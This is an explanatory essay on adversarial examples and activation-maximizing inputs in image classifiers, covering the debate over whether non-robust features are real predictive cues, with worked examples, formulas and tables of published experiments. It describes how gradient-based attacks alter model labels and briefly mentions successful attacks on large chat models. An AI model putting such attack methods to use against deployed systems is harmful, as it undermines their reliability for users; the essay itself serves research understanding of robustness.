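# Non-robust predictive features and whether unnatural maximizing inputs reflect real concepts

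## What a maximizing input is and three ways to read one

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Most are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, the weights, come from training on labeled photographs. ImageNet, the standard collection for this work, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Once a network is trained, a researcher can freeze the weights, pick a class such as "cat", and alter a picture bit by bit until the search can't raise the network's score for "cat" any further. The result is a maximizing input, and it often looks like static to people.

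Researchers disagree about what such a picture reveals. The network may never have learned what a cat is, it may track cats quite accurately by cues that people cannot see, or the static may reflect the search more than the network. The question matters beyond pictures because developers might use a learned measure of what people value to choose among options that no person has labeled. Zack M. Davis's 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes the worry, still in dispute, that a measure that is almost always right on natural inputs may behave very differently on the highly optimized inputs such a search finds.

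### Logits and gradients

A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three color values per pixel, is a list of 150,528 numbers. Call the list $x$. For each class $c$ the network computes a raw score, the logit $S_c(x)$, and a final step named softmax turns all the logits into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

A class's logit is roughly the evidence for that class, but its probability also depends on the evidence for every other class. A search that raises the probability of "cat" can therefore succeed by lowering the evidence for "dog". Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman maximized the logit for this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). *Feature Visualization* (Distill, 2017) also reports that maximizing logits produces better images, but leaves open whether this is instead because softmax is harder to optimize through.

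The gradient of a logit with respect to the pixels is another list of 150,528 numbers, one for each color value, that give the rate at which the logit rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes weight updates during training, also computes this list. Gradient ascent on the input means taking a small step along the gradient, recomputing the gradient at the new picture, and repeating. The logit is nearly linear very close to the starting picture, so $S_c(x+\delta) \approx S_c(x) + w\cdot\delta$, where $w$ is the gradient and $\delta$ is the change to the picture.

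### Two searches with different limits

One version of the search starts from a real photograph $x_0$ and has to stay near it:

$$\max_{\delta}\ S_t(x_0+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $t$ is a wrong class. If the network now gives the label $t$ and people see no difference, the result is an adversarial example. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term and solved a close variant of the problem, which is to find the smallest change that produces a chosen label. Later attacks often lower the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) for class $t$, which raises the logit of $t$ relative to the other logits.

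Activation maximization usually starts from a blank picture or from random noise, with a loose limit or none. Simonyan and colleagues wrote it as

$$\max_{x}\ S_c(x) - \lambda\|x\|_2^2$$

and began from a blank image. The penalty, with strength $\lambda$, discourages extreme pixel values. Set $\lambda$ to zero and only the range of valid pixel values remains as a limit. The two searches can use the same network and the same gradient; what separates them is where they begin and how far they may go.

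The limit $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. For the 224-by-224 photograph, with every color value between 0 and 1, an L-infinity budget of 1/255 lets each value move by one step of the usual 8-bit scale. If all of them move that far, the L2 size of the change is about 1.5. An all-black and an all-white picture are 388 apart in L2, while two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart, according to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. The main setting in *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is an L2 budget of 1, which is enough to turn one color value of one pixel from fully off to fully on, or to move every value by two-thirds of an 8-bit step.

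*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses only the linear approximation to explain how such a small change can alter a label. Suppose each of the $n$ values moves by $\varepsilon$, up where its gradient entry is positive and down where it is negative. Together these moves raise the logit by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a gradient entry. For the photograph above and $\varepsilon = 1/255$, that is about $590m$. If the moves had random directions, they would mostly cancel, leaving a typical change of about $1.5m$ when the entries are of similar size. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, recounts the 2014 paper's demonstration, in which a perturbation the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image changed a network's label from "panda" to "gibbon", with 99.3% confidence.

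Adversarial training means training a model on worst-case perturbed inputs that keep their original labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the objective as a min-max problem, which for $N$ training pictures comes to

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L(x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i;\, \theta)$$

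where the inner step looks for the allowed change $\delta_i$ that raises the loss $L$ most on picture $x_i$ with label $y_i$, and the outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ to bring that worst-case loss down.

### What the searches find

An adversarial example looks like the photograph it came from. The difference between the two, called the perturbation, usually looks like noise when magnified. But in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), averaging the perturbations that several networks produced for the same image revealed shapes that people can recognize, including a frog.

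The search gives stranger results when it isn't kept close to a photograph. *Feature Visualization* describes an image full of noise and meaningless high-frequency patterns, which alternate over a few pixels, and links these patterns to adversarial examples. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports the same kind of pattern from naive optimization toward directions inside a network that represent concepts such as "boat" or "horse". The penalty Simonyan and colleagues used helped somewhat, and their pictures showed dog faces, fox ears and cup handles.

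In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that a network would label with high confidence, without trying to make them recognizable. Gradient ascent produced mostly unrecognizable images that an ImageNet network labeled with 99.99% confidence. They also tried two searches that use no gradient and instead mutate images and keep the high scorers. Mutating individual pixels produced images like television static, and after 20,000 rounds reached 99% confidence for only 45 of the 1,000 classes. Mutating a small program that draws regular patterns did far better. The image it produced for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background but was plainly not a baseball.

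This is odd because these networks label photographs well and tolerate a good deal of ordinary damage. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced it to zero. As they put it, one would expect a network that generalizes well to ignore a tiny change, because such a change cannot alter what kind of object a picture shows. Larger networks have the same problem. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) cite successful attacks on GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, and knew of no remedy that worked at scale.

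Maximizing inputs also produce unusually high scores. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) used a model that predicts brain activity to optimize a stimulus for the brain area that responds most to faces. The predicted response to this stimulus was about four times as high as the predicted response to a portrait photograph. Its authors warn against concluding that the model treats the stimulus as a face in any everyday sense.

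### Three readings

On the wrong-concept reading, a strange maximizing input shows that the model learned something other than the intended concept. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples suggest classifiers do not learn "the true underlying concepts". They compared the classifier to a Potemkin village, because it works well on natural data but is exposed as a fake on inputs that rarely occur there. If this is right, the network's "cat" label matches real cats in the kinds of pictures people have checked, but not in other kinds.

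The alien-concept reading comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Training rewards only accuracy, so a faint texture that goes with cats is as good a cue as ears or a tail. Ilyas and colleagues call a function of the input a useful feature if it correlates with the correct label across the data distribution. The feature is non-robust if a small perturbation can destroy or reverse that correlation. On this view, the network tracks the category accurately, using real cues that people do not use or see. The main evidence is that networks trained only on adversarial images labeled ordinary photographs well.

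A feature is "useful" here if it helps on average. Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Only the ordinary network was right on 5,002 of them, and only the adversarially trained one on 2,140. When fine detail was removed from those 2,140, the ordinary network got almost a third of them right, so the same sort of cue that helps on most photographs seems to mislead on some.

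On the artifact reading, the strangeness comes from the optimization, or from regions of picture space without data, and reveals little about the concept. Many networks skip pixels or merge neighboring ones as they process a picture, and according to *Feature Visualization* these operations create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, which the search then follows. A classifier also assigns every possible picture to a class, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that the region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the part that real examples occupy. Training examples do little to fix the scores outside that part. A defender of the wrong-concept reading can answer that a concept of "cat" ought to exclude static even if no training example was static, and much of the disagreement is about whether that is a fair demand.

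Buckner uses "artifact" in another sense. He asks which of the inscrutable cues are real features of the world that only "alien" perception can detect, and which are by-products of deep learning's processing, like lens flares in photography. These by-products can still help with prediction, unlike an artifact of the search, which is what the word means here.

The readings make different predictions about three things that researchers can test.

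| Reading | Does the pattern help to label new natural images? | Does it transfer to separately trained models? | Does it change when the optimization method changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong concept | No, or only on images gathered in the same way as the training set | Yes if the mistake comes from shared data or training methods, no if it belongs to one model | In appearance, but other methods should keep finding high-scoring non-cats |
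| Alien concept | Yes | Yes, because other models learn the same cues | In appearance, but the predictive cues should remain |
| Artifact | No | Weakly, and mainly between models with similar internal layouts | Yes, a great deal |

The wrong-concept row is hedged because networks can learn shortcuts. A network that has learned "green pasture" instead of "cow" will do well on new photographs from the same source and badly on cows at the beach. Success on ordinary test photographs is therefore evidence against the pattern being an accident of one network, but it does not by itself show that the network has learned the right category.

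*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) makes the predictions for adversarial examples more precise. If a perturbation works through predictive features, a new model should be able to learn from it, other models should respond to it, and it should survive the random flips and crops used in training. An adversarial bug, which exploits a quirk of one trained model and changes no useful feature, should fail all three tests. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues expect real cases to lie on a spectrum between the two.

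Transfer is the weakest of the tests for telling the readings apart, because two models can share a mistake as easily as a real concept. Transfer can also be partial. A second network of different design gave the same label to 20.7% of the pictures that Nguyen and colleagues evolved against one ImageNet network, compared with about 0.1% expected by chance.

The cleanest comparison of optimization methods so far holds the network fixed. Fort and Whitaker used CLIP, a family of networks that score how well a picture matches a text. Optimizing the pixels directly produced the usual noise. Averaging over several networks and over randomly shifted, noisy copies of the picture added some structure. They then built the picture as a sum of layers, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224, and optimized all the layers at once. This produced recognizable volcanoes and street scenes. The artifact reading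 predicts such a change. However, Ilyas and colleagues had already argued that methods which force a natural look hide cues that are meaningful to the model, and *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) likewise cautions that hand-made constraints may bring in outside biases. The layers might be partly responsible for the volcano's shape, and the network still gives the noise a high score.

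A reading can also be right about only one of the two searches. The 2019 evidence concerns perturbations within a small budget of real photographs, where the data still provide some information about what the scores should be. A search that starts from noise with no budget can end hundreds of L2 units from any photograph, and the 2019 evidence doesn't settle whether the same cues are at work there.

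## The argument that adversarial patterns are predictive features

Before 2019, most researchers treated adversarial examples as aberrations. Some blamed the number of dimensions in a picture, which can leave nearly every picture close to a class boundary. Others blamed overfitting, in which a network learns patterns that appear in its training set only by chance. If overfitting were the only cause, better training would solve the problem. Ilyas and colleagues proposed instead that the perturbations work because they change features that help to label new pictures.

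Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) described two possible worlds in *Discussion and Author Responses*. In World 1, a network's score reacts strongly to some pattern that is unrelated to the labels of natural pictures, so an attacker can change the network's prediction by adding a little of the pattern. In World 2, the pattern is correlated with a class in natural pictures, and the network relies on it for that reason. A new network trained on pictures whose only link to their labels is the adversarial perturbation should fail on natural pictures in World 1 and do well on them in World 2.

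### Useful features and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a two-class problem, with the label $y$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$. A feature is any function $f:\mathcal{X}\to\mathbb{R}$ that turns a picture into a number. It could measure how furry the picture looks or return the value of one pixel. They scale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, so that multiplying a feature by ten does not make it seem more useful.

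A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ \ge\ \rho$$

When the two classes are equally common, the left side is the ordinary correlation between the feature and the label. Flipping the sign of a negatively correlated feature makes it useful.

A feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if it stays correlated with the label after the worst allowed change to each picture:

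$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed changes, usually those within the perturbation budget, and "inf" is the lowest value an attacker can reach. A useful, non-robust feature is $\rho$-useful for some $\rho$ clearly above zero, but is not $\gamma$-robust for any $\gamma\ge 0$. Its worst-case average is therefore below zero, so an attacker can, on average, make the feature point to the wrong class rather than just weaken it.

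These definitions depend on human perception only through $\Delta$, the set of allowed perturbations. Researchers choose its norm and budget so that people will not notice the perturbations, and a different choice would make different features non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial examples a "human" phenomenon.

A classifier in this framework is a weighted vote among features:

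$$C(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(b+\sum_{f\in F} w_f\, f(x)\Big)$$

In a deep network, the features $F$ are the outputs of the penultimate layer, because the last layer only takes a weighted sum of them. Standard training gives weight to useful features, both robust and non-robust. Adversarial training discourages the use of non-robust features, because relying on a feature that an attacker can reverse raises the worst-case loss.

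### A worked example with 10,000 pixels

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a simple data model in which non-robust features are easy to see. An example is a picture with 10,000 pixels, each an independent random number with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.05 times the label, which is $+1$ or $-1$. The sign of a single pixel matches the label only 52% of the time, so one pixel is nearly useless for predicting the label.

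The average of all the pixels also has a mean of 0.05 times the label, but its standard deviation is only $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$. The mean is five standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average gives the wrong label about once in 3.5 million pictures. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.1 against the label, which is a tenth of a pixel's standard deviation, the mean of the average becomes $-0.05$ times the label, and its sign is right only about once in 3.5 million pictures. In the terms defined above, the scaled average has a usefulness of 0.98 and a worst-case value of $-0.98$.

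The model also includes one robust feature, which can be pictured as a stripe with a value of $+1$ or $-1$. The value matches the label 95% of the time, and a change of 0.1 is far too small to reverse it. A classifier that uses only the stripe is 95% accurate with or without an attacker, and a classifier has to use the pixels to do better than that.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with an ordinary error rate of $a$ has an accuracy of at most $19a$ under this attack, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean pictures is at most 19% accurate on attacked ones. Pictures whose stripe shows the wrong class make up 5% of the total, so a classifier with a 1% error rate can mislabel at most a fifth of them. When the attack changes a picture with a correct stripe, its pixels lean toward the other class, and it looks exactly like a wrong-stripe picture from that class. The classifier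 assigns most such pictures to that class, so it gives most attacked pictures the wrong label. More data does not help, since even the best possible classifier for this distribution relies on the pixels.

With these numbers, a standard linear classifier scores above 99% on clean pictures and below 1% on attacked ones, while adversarial training produces the stripe rule, which scores 95% on both. Networks trained on separate samples from this distribution would all learn to use the pixels, so an attack made for one would also fool the others.

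### Filtering a dataset through a network

Real photographs don't come with a list of their features. Ilyas and colleagues got around this by using a trained network as a filter, mostly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. They first trained a robust network by adversarial training. For each training photograph $x$ they then started from a different photograph, picked at random, and changed its pixels to solve

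$$\min_{x_r}\ \|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$$

where $g$ is the output of the robust network's penultimate layer. After 1,000 steps of gradient descent they gave the new picture $x_r$ the label of $x$. The result is a dataset called $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_R$.

The optimization starts from a randomly chosen photograph that has nothing to do with the label. Any feature that the robust network ignores should keep roughly the value it had in that photograph, so only the features that the network uses should still predict the label. This assumes that the optimization does not change the ignored features, which the researchers could not check directly.

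They repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter to make a control dataset, $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{NR}$. Its pictures look more like the random starting photographs than like the photographs whose labels they carry. They then trained new networks on each dataset with ordinary training and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test photographs, with and without an attack.

| Training set | Training method | Accuracy, no attack | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
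|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CIFAR-10 | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_R$ (robust filter) | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{NR}$ (ordinary filter) | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training on $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_R$ raised accuracy at the smaller budget from about 4% to 48%. Stronger attacks of up to 2,500 steps lowered the 48% by at most two points. The control shows that the filtering procedure does not itself create robustness. The results also held when the new network had a different architecture (the layout of its layers) from the filter, so the pictures did not simply encode the filter's weights.

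Engstrom and colleagues conclude that no standard ingredient of training, such as the optimizer or the type of network, makes a network vulnerable on every dataset, because the same ingredients produced a fairly robust network here. This result is narrow, because the filter still had to come from adversarial training, and the new network recovered only a little over half of the filter's robustness at the smaller budget. Part of the shortfall comes from the change of dataset, since the same network scored 62% under attack on new pictures made with the robust filter.

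One variation in the paper's appendix comes closer to the maximizing inputs that people find strangest. The search started from random noise, ran for 10,000 steps, and was limited only by the valid range of pixel values. The pictures looked like the original photographs when the search used the robust filter but not when it used the ordinary one. A network trained on the ordinary filter's pictures still labeled 45.6% of real test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. So at least some pictures that start as noise and stay unrecognizable contain real information about the classes. However, this search matched the internal response to a real photograph, and maximizing a single logit may give different results.

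### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

$\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{NR}$ cannot show what non-robust features do alone, because an ordinary network uses robust features too. Ilyas and colleagues built a second pair of datasets to isolate the non-robust features. In their example, they perturb a photograph of a dog slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat, then add it to a new training set with the label "cat". To a person it still looks like a dog, so the label seems wrong. They do this to every photograph in the training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

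In symbols, each picture $x$ becomes

$$x_{adv}=\arg\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L_C(x',t)$$

where $L_C$ is the loss of the ordinary network and $t$ is the new label. The L2 budget was 0.5 for CIFAR-10, which amounts to a little over two steps of the 8-bit scale if spread evenly over all the color values. For restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as "dog", "bird" and "insect", the budget was 3.

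The two datasets differ only in how $t$ is chosen. It is random in $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{rand}$, while in $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{det}$ a fixed rule sets it to the next class on the list, so every picture from class 3 gets the label of class 4.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{rand}$ | 63.3% | 87.9% |
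| $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{det}$ | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 column is easier to interpret, because its ten classes are the same size and guessing gives 10%. In restricted ImageNet, dogs account for 118 of the 203 original classes. If the test set keeps those proportions, a program that always answered "dog" would score 58%. The 64.4% is therefore less striking than it looks, although the shifted labels in $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{det}$ would not train a network to favor that answer.

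Although its score is lower, $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{det}$ provides the stronger evidence. Engstrom and colleagues explain why with an example that has a single robust feature, equal to $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and an attack that can move it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature is initially uncorrelated with the new label, and the attack raises the correlation to about $+0.1$. A new network could learn this weak correlation with an ordinary, visible feature and do well on real photographs without using any non-robust feature. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that this does happen to some extent.

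When the labels follow a fixed rule, the trace cannot improve test accuracy. Every cat has the label "dog" and every dog the label "cat", so the feature starts with a correlation of $-1$ to the new label, and the attack only brings it to $-0.9$. A network that learned from this feature would label real cats as dogs and do worse than guessing. Visible cues predict the labels in $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{det}$ very well, but they lead to wrong answers on the test. To reach 43.7%, a network has to use something else, and rely on it often enough to outweigh the visible cues.

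The 10,000-pixel example shows how this can happen. Suppose the attacker shifts every pixel by 0.1 toward the wrong class, leaves the stripe alone, and swaps the label. The pixels of a picture now labeled $-1$ average $-0.05$, as in a natural picture of that class, but the stripe disagrees with the new label 95% of the time. For a learner that weighs this evidence correctly, the pixels of a typical picture contribute about 50 to the log-odds (the logarithm of how much likelier one class is than the other) and the stripe about 3. On a typical natural picture, the learner's reversed interpretation of the stripe subtracts 3 from the pixels' 50, leaving log-odds of about 47 in favor of the right class.

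The balance is much closer in real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues also scored the $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{det}$ network against test labels shifted by the same rule, to measure how often it followed the visible cues. It did so on 16.2% of the photographs and gave the true label on 43.7%. Its answer matched neither label on the remaining 40%.

They then rebuilt the dataset using a robust network. Small perturbations rarely change a robust network's answer, so these pictures should contain few reversed features, and a new network should learn the shifted labels from what people can see. The new network gave the true label for 5.8% of the test photographs and the shifted label for 65.5%. This result makes it hard to argue that the 43.7% is a quirk of the procedure, because the same procedure gave the opposite result when the perturbations came from a robust network.

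The networks trained on $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{det}$ and $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{rand}$ also scored 44% and 55% on CIFAR-10.1, a set of test photographs that other researchers collected later and on which networks generally score lower. The hidden cues are therefore present in more than one set of test photographs, although both sets were gathered in similar ways.

The experiments also imply that at least some fragile cues are themselves predictive, which does not follow from the definitions. Suppose a feature is the sum of a visible cue that predicts the label and a fragile one that predicts nothing. An attacker can reverse the sum by changing the fragile cue, so the feature counts as useful and non-robust, although only the visible cue is useful. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows such cases. But if all non-robust features were like this, the attack in $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{det}$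 would change only the useless cues, and a new network would tie the visible ones to the wrong class and fail the test. The networks in the experiment did not fail.

Two theoretical papers have since shown that simple networks can learn in this way. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* covers networks with one hidden layer, trained on samples that are all at right angles to each other, and finds that even a perturbation of a few pixels can hold enough information about a class to learn from. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* drops the restriction on the data but requires a very wide network. In that setting, a network trained on mislabeled adversarial examples makes the same predictions as one trained on clean, correctly labeled pictures. Networks in practical use are deeper and narrower, so these proofs only partly explain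 the experimental result.

### Why attacks transfer

On the alien-concept reading, attacks transfer between separately trained networks because the networks learn the same cues. Ilyas and colleagues therefore predicted that architectures better at learning the cues a given network uses would also be easier to fool with that network's adversarial examples.

They made a $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{det}$ dataset with a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and trained five architectures on it. Separately, they trained the same five on ordinary photographs and attacked them with adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50. The attacks more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from the mislabeled pictures. The pattern held when they counted an attack as successful only if it produced the wrong label the attacker wanted.

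A correlation across only five points is weak evidence, and it might have another explanation. An architecture that resembles the ResNet-50 might share its quirks and therefore be good at learning from its perturbations. But shared quirks alone would not help a network label real photographs, which all of these networks were tested on. Engstrom and colleagues also point to *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), which constructs adversarial examples that do not transfer. New networks could not learn from them either, as the account predicts.

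Ilyas and colleagues also cite earlier work that fits this argument. In a 2018 paper, Jetley, Lord and Torr found patterns that mean nothing to people and can fool a network, but that the network needs in order to classify ordinary pictures.

### The same cues in medical pictures

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both contain everyday photographs, so the hidden cues might have been specific to that kind of image. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the mislabeling experiment on five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images: PathMNIST (tissue slides), PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays), OctMNIST (retinal scans), OrganSMNIST (CT slices) and BreastMNIST (ultrasound). They used 32-by-32 images, an L-infinity budget of 4/255, and random target labels.

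Networks trained only on the mislabeled pictures beat guessing on all five datasets. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class so that a common class cannot dominate, was 59.24% on PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. An adversarially trained network reached 83.68% on PneumoniaMNIST, only about two points higher. Doubling the budget did not change the overall pattern.

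With random labels, the networks could still learn from the faint visible traces that $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{det}$ rules out, so Mouton and colleagues' claim that these networks must rely on non-robust features alone is too strong for the datasets with many classes. PneumoniaMNIST and BreastMNIST have only two classes, so if the target always differed from the true class, every label was flipped and the test was as strict as $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{det}$.

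In the second half of the study, the researchers measured how the hidden cues affect accuracy. Adversarial training, which discourages a network from using them, lowered accuracy from 88.55% to 76.08% on PathMNIST and from 82.90% to 72.60% on OctMNIST. But when the researchers altered the test pictures with blur, noise, compression and changes of contrast, the adversarially trained network scored higher than the ordinary one on every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST. Averaged over these changes, it scored 45.78% on PathMNIST, compared with 24.89% for the ordinary network, and 60.90% on OctMNIST, compared with 27.72%.

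The drop on damaged images weakens one version of the alien-concept reading. It shows that a network can track a category accurately in one set of pictures using cues that fail on slightly worse copies. Those cues may still be real properties of the tissue slides, since blur and noise destroy faint patterns first, and even compressing the file can make a real cue useless. Mouton and colleagues used only artificial damage. They did not test pictures from a different hospital or scanner, which would give better evidence of whether the cues belong to the disease or to the equipment.

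### A mismatch between two ways of measuring distance

Ilyas and colleagues also analyzed a problem simple enough to solve exactly. Two classes are equally common, and the pictures of each form a Gaussian cloud, the multidimensional version of a bell curve:

$$x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_*,\ \Sigma_*)$$

The clouds have centers at $\mu_*$ and $-\mu_*$ and share a covariance matrix $\Sigma_*$, which determines their shape. Fitting these parameters by maximum likelihood gives the classifier $\operatorname{sign}(x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu)$. Because of the factor $\Sigma^{-1}$, the classifier measures distance relative to how much the data vary, so a change of one unit matters much more in directions where pictures of the same class hardly differ. A limit on the L2 size of an attack treats all directions equally, so the attacker will look for directions where a small L2 change is large by the classifier's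 measure.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose the class centers are $(1,\ 0.1)$ and $(-1,\ -0.1)$, and the data have a standard deviation of 1 in the first (wide) direction and 0.1 in the second (narrow) direction. The two directions are equally informative, because each center lies one standard deviation from zero in both. The classifier's weights are 1 for the wide direction and 10 for the narrow one. It is right 92% of the time, but an L2 change of 0.2 can move a class center to the decision boundary. A classifier that used only the wide direction would be right 84% of the time, and moving a center to its boundary would take a change of 1.

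The paper's first theorem gives the general cost. Suppose the attacker pays a price $C$ for the size of the change, and let $v_1,\dots,v_d$ be the variances of the data in each direction. The loss that the attack adds is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{C v_i}{C v_i-1}\right)^2-d$$

For a fixed total variance, the classifier's vulnerability is smallest when all the variances are equal. With $C=2$ and two variances of 1, it is 6. With variances of 1.4 and 0.6, which have the same total, it is about 36, nearly all of it from the narrower direction. The classifier has learned the shape of the data perfectly, so the vulnerability comes from that shape.

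The 10,000-pixel example has equal variances, so its mismatch has a different cause. An L-infinity limit lets every pixel change at once, and changing each of the 10,000 pixels by only 0.1 moves the image an L2 distance of 10, which is the full distance between the two class centers.

A second theorem describes what adversarial training does to the Gaussian classifier. The learned centers stay correct, but for small enough budgets the learned covariance becomes

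$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma_*+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma_*+\tfrac14\Sigma_*^2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $1/\lambda$ tends to grow with the budget. The effect is to treat narrow directions as if they were wider than they are. Take $1/\lambda=0.1$ in the two-direction case. The weights change from 1 and 10 to about 0.84 and 0.73, accuracy falls from 92% to 86%, and the L2 change needed to carry a class center to the boundary rises from 0.2 to 0.82.

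This may also explain why perturbations look like noise. The ordinary classifier's gradient points almost entirely along the narrow direction, at about 79 degrees to the line that joins the class centers. After adversarial training, the angle is about 35 degrees. The paper's third theorem proves a version of this for the worst-case choice of centers. To a person, the ordinary classifier's gradient would hardly resemble the difference between typical members of the two classes, even though this classifier is more accurate than the adversarially trained one.

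Making a classifier robust does not always make it less accurate. Ilyas and colleagues also give a distribution in which, unlike in the 10,000-pixel model, one classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Standard training still produces a fragile classifier on this distribution, because many classifiers fit the data perfectly and the standard loss favors one that uses the fragile feature.

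### What Ilyas and colleagues did not claim

Engstrom and colleagues claim that standard attacks do change predictive features, so removing every bug would still leave networks vulnerable. They say they did not claim that adversarial examples are never bugs, although the paper's title suggests it. Earlier theoretical work had already proved that overfitting and high dimensions can produce adversarial examples, and they accept Nakkiran's non-transferable attacks as a real case of bugs.

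They also deny that the dataset is the only cause. A dataset can contain a useful non-robust feature that a particular network never learns, and some features may be learnable only by certain architectures. The results with $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_R$ show that changing the data alone can make a network much more robust, so the data must play some part.

Several older explanations are compatible with this one. Ilyas and colleagues regard Schmidt and colleagues' theory that robust learning needs far more data than ordinary learning as a natural consequence of their own view, because a network that has to ignore fragile cues gets less information from each picture. They are more critical of Goodfellow and colleagues' proposal that networks are vulnerable because they are nearly linear, because some attacks succeed where the linear approximation fails and less linear networks have not been more robust.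 They also reject the idea that adversarial examples come only from a decision boundary that overfitting has tilted too close to the data, since a new network trained on such perturbations would learn nothing about real photographs.

The accuracy figures don't measure how much of a typical perturbation consists of predictive features. The 43.7% came from a network trained on tens of thousands of perturbed pictures, and a weak but consistent signal in each picture could be enough to produce that accuracy. The rest of each perturbation could be specific to the network attacked.

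## Objections to the experiments and adversarial examples that carry no features

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues, with replies. The paper's results held up, although results about adversarial examples often fail to replicate because a researcher who tests a defense also has to attack it and can easily use too weak an attack. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, who had both been skeptical, each rebuilt the mislabeled datasets from scratch and found that new networks did learn from them. Since then, the dispute has been over why networks can learn from such images and how many adversarial examples the paper's explanation covers.

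### Visible cues that leak into the perturbations

When the new labels are random, attacks can leave faint traces of visible cues. Goh tested how much of the learning on $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{rand}$ came from these traces.

To measure this, Goh needed features that were certain to be robust, and took ten, one for each class, from a linear classifier trained to be robust on CIFAR-10. The effect of the worst allowed change on a linear function can be calculated exactly, so Goh could prove that no L2 change of up to 0.25 would reverse a feature's average correlation with its class. Goh then trained a second linear classifier on $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{rand}$ using only these ten features, and it labeled 23.5% of the real test photographs correctly.

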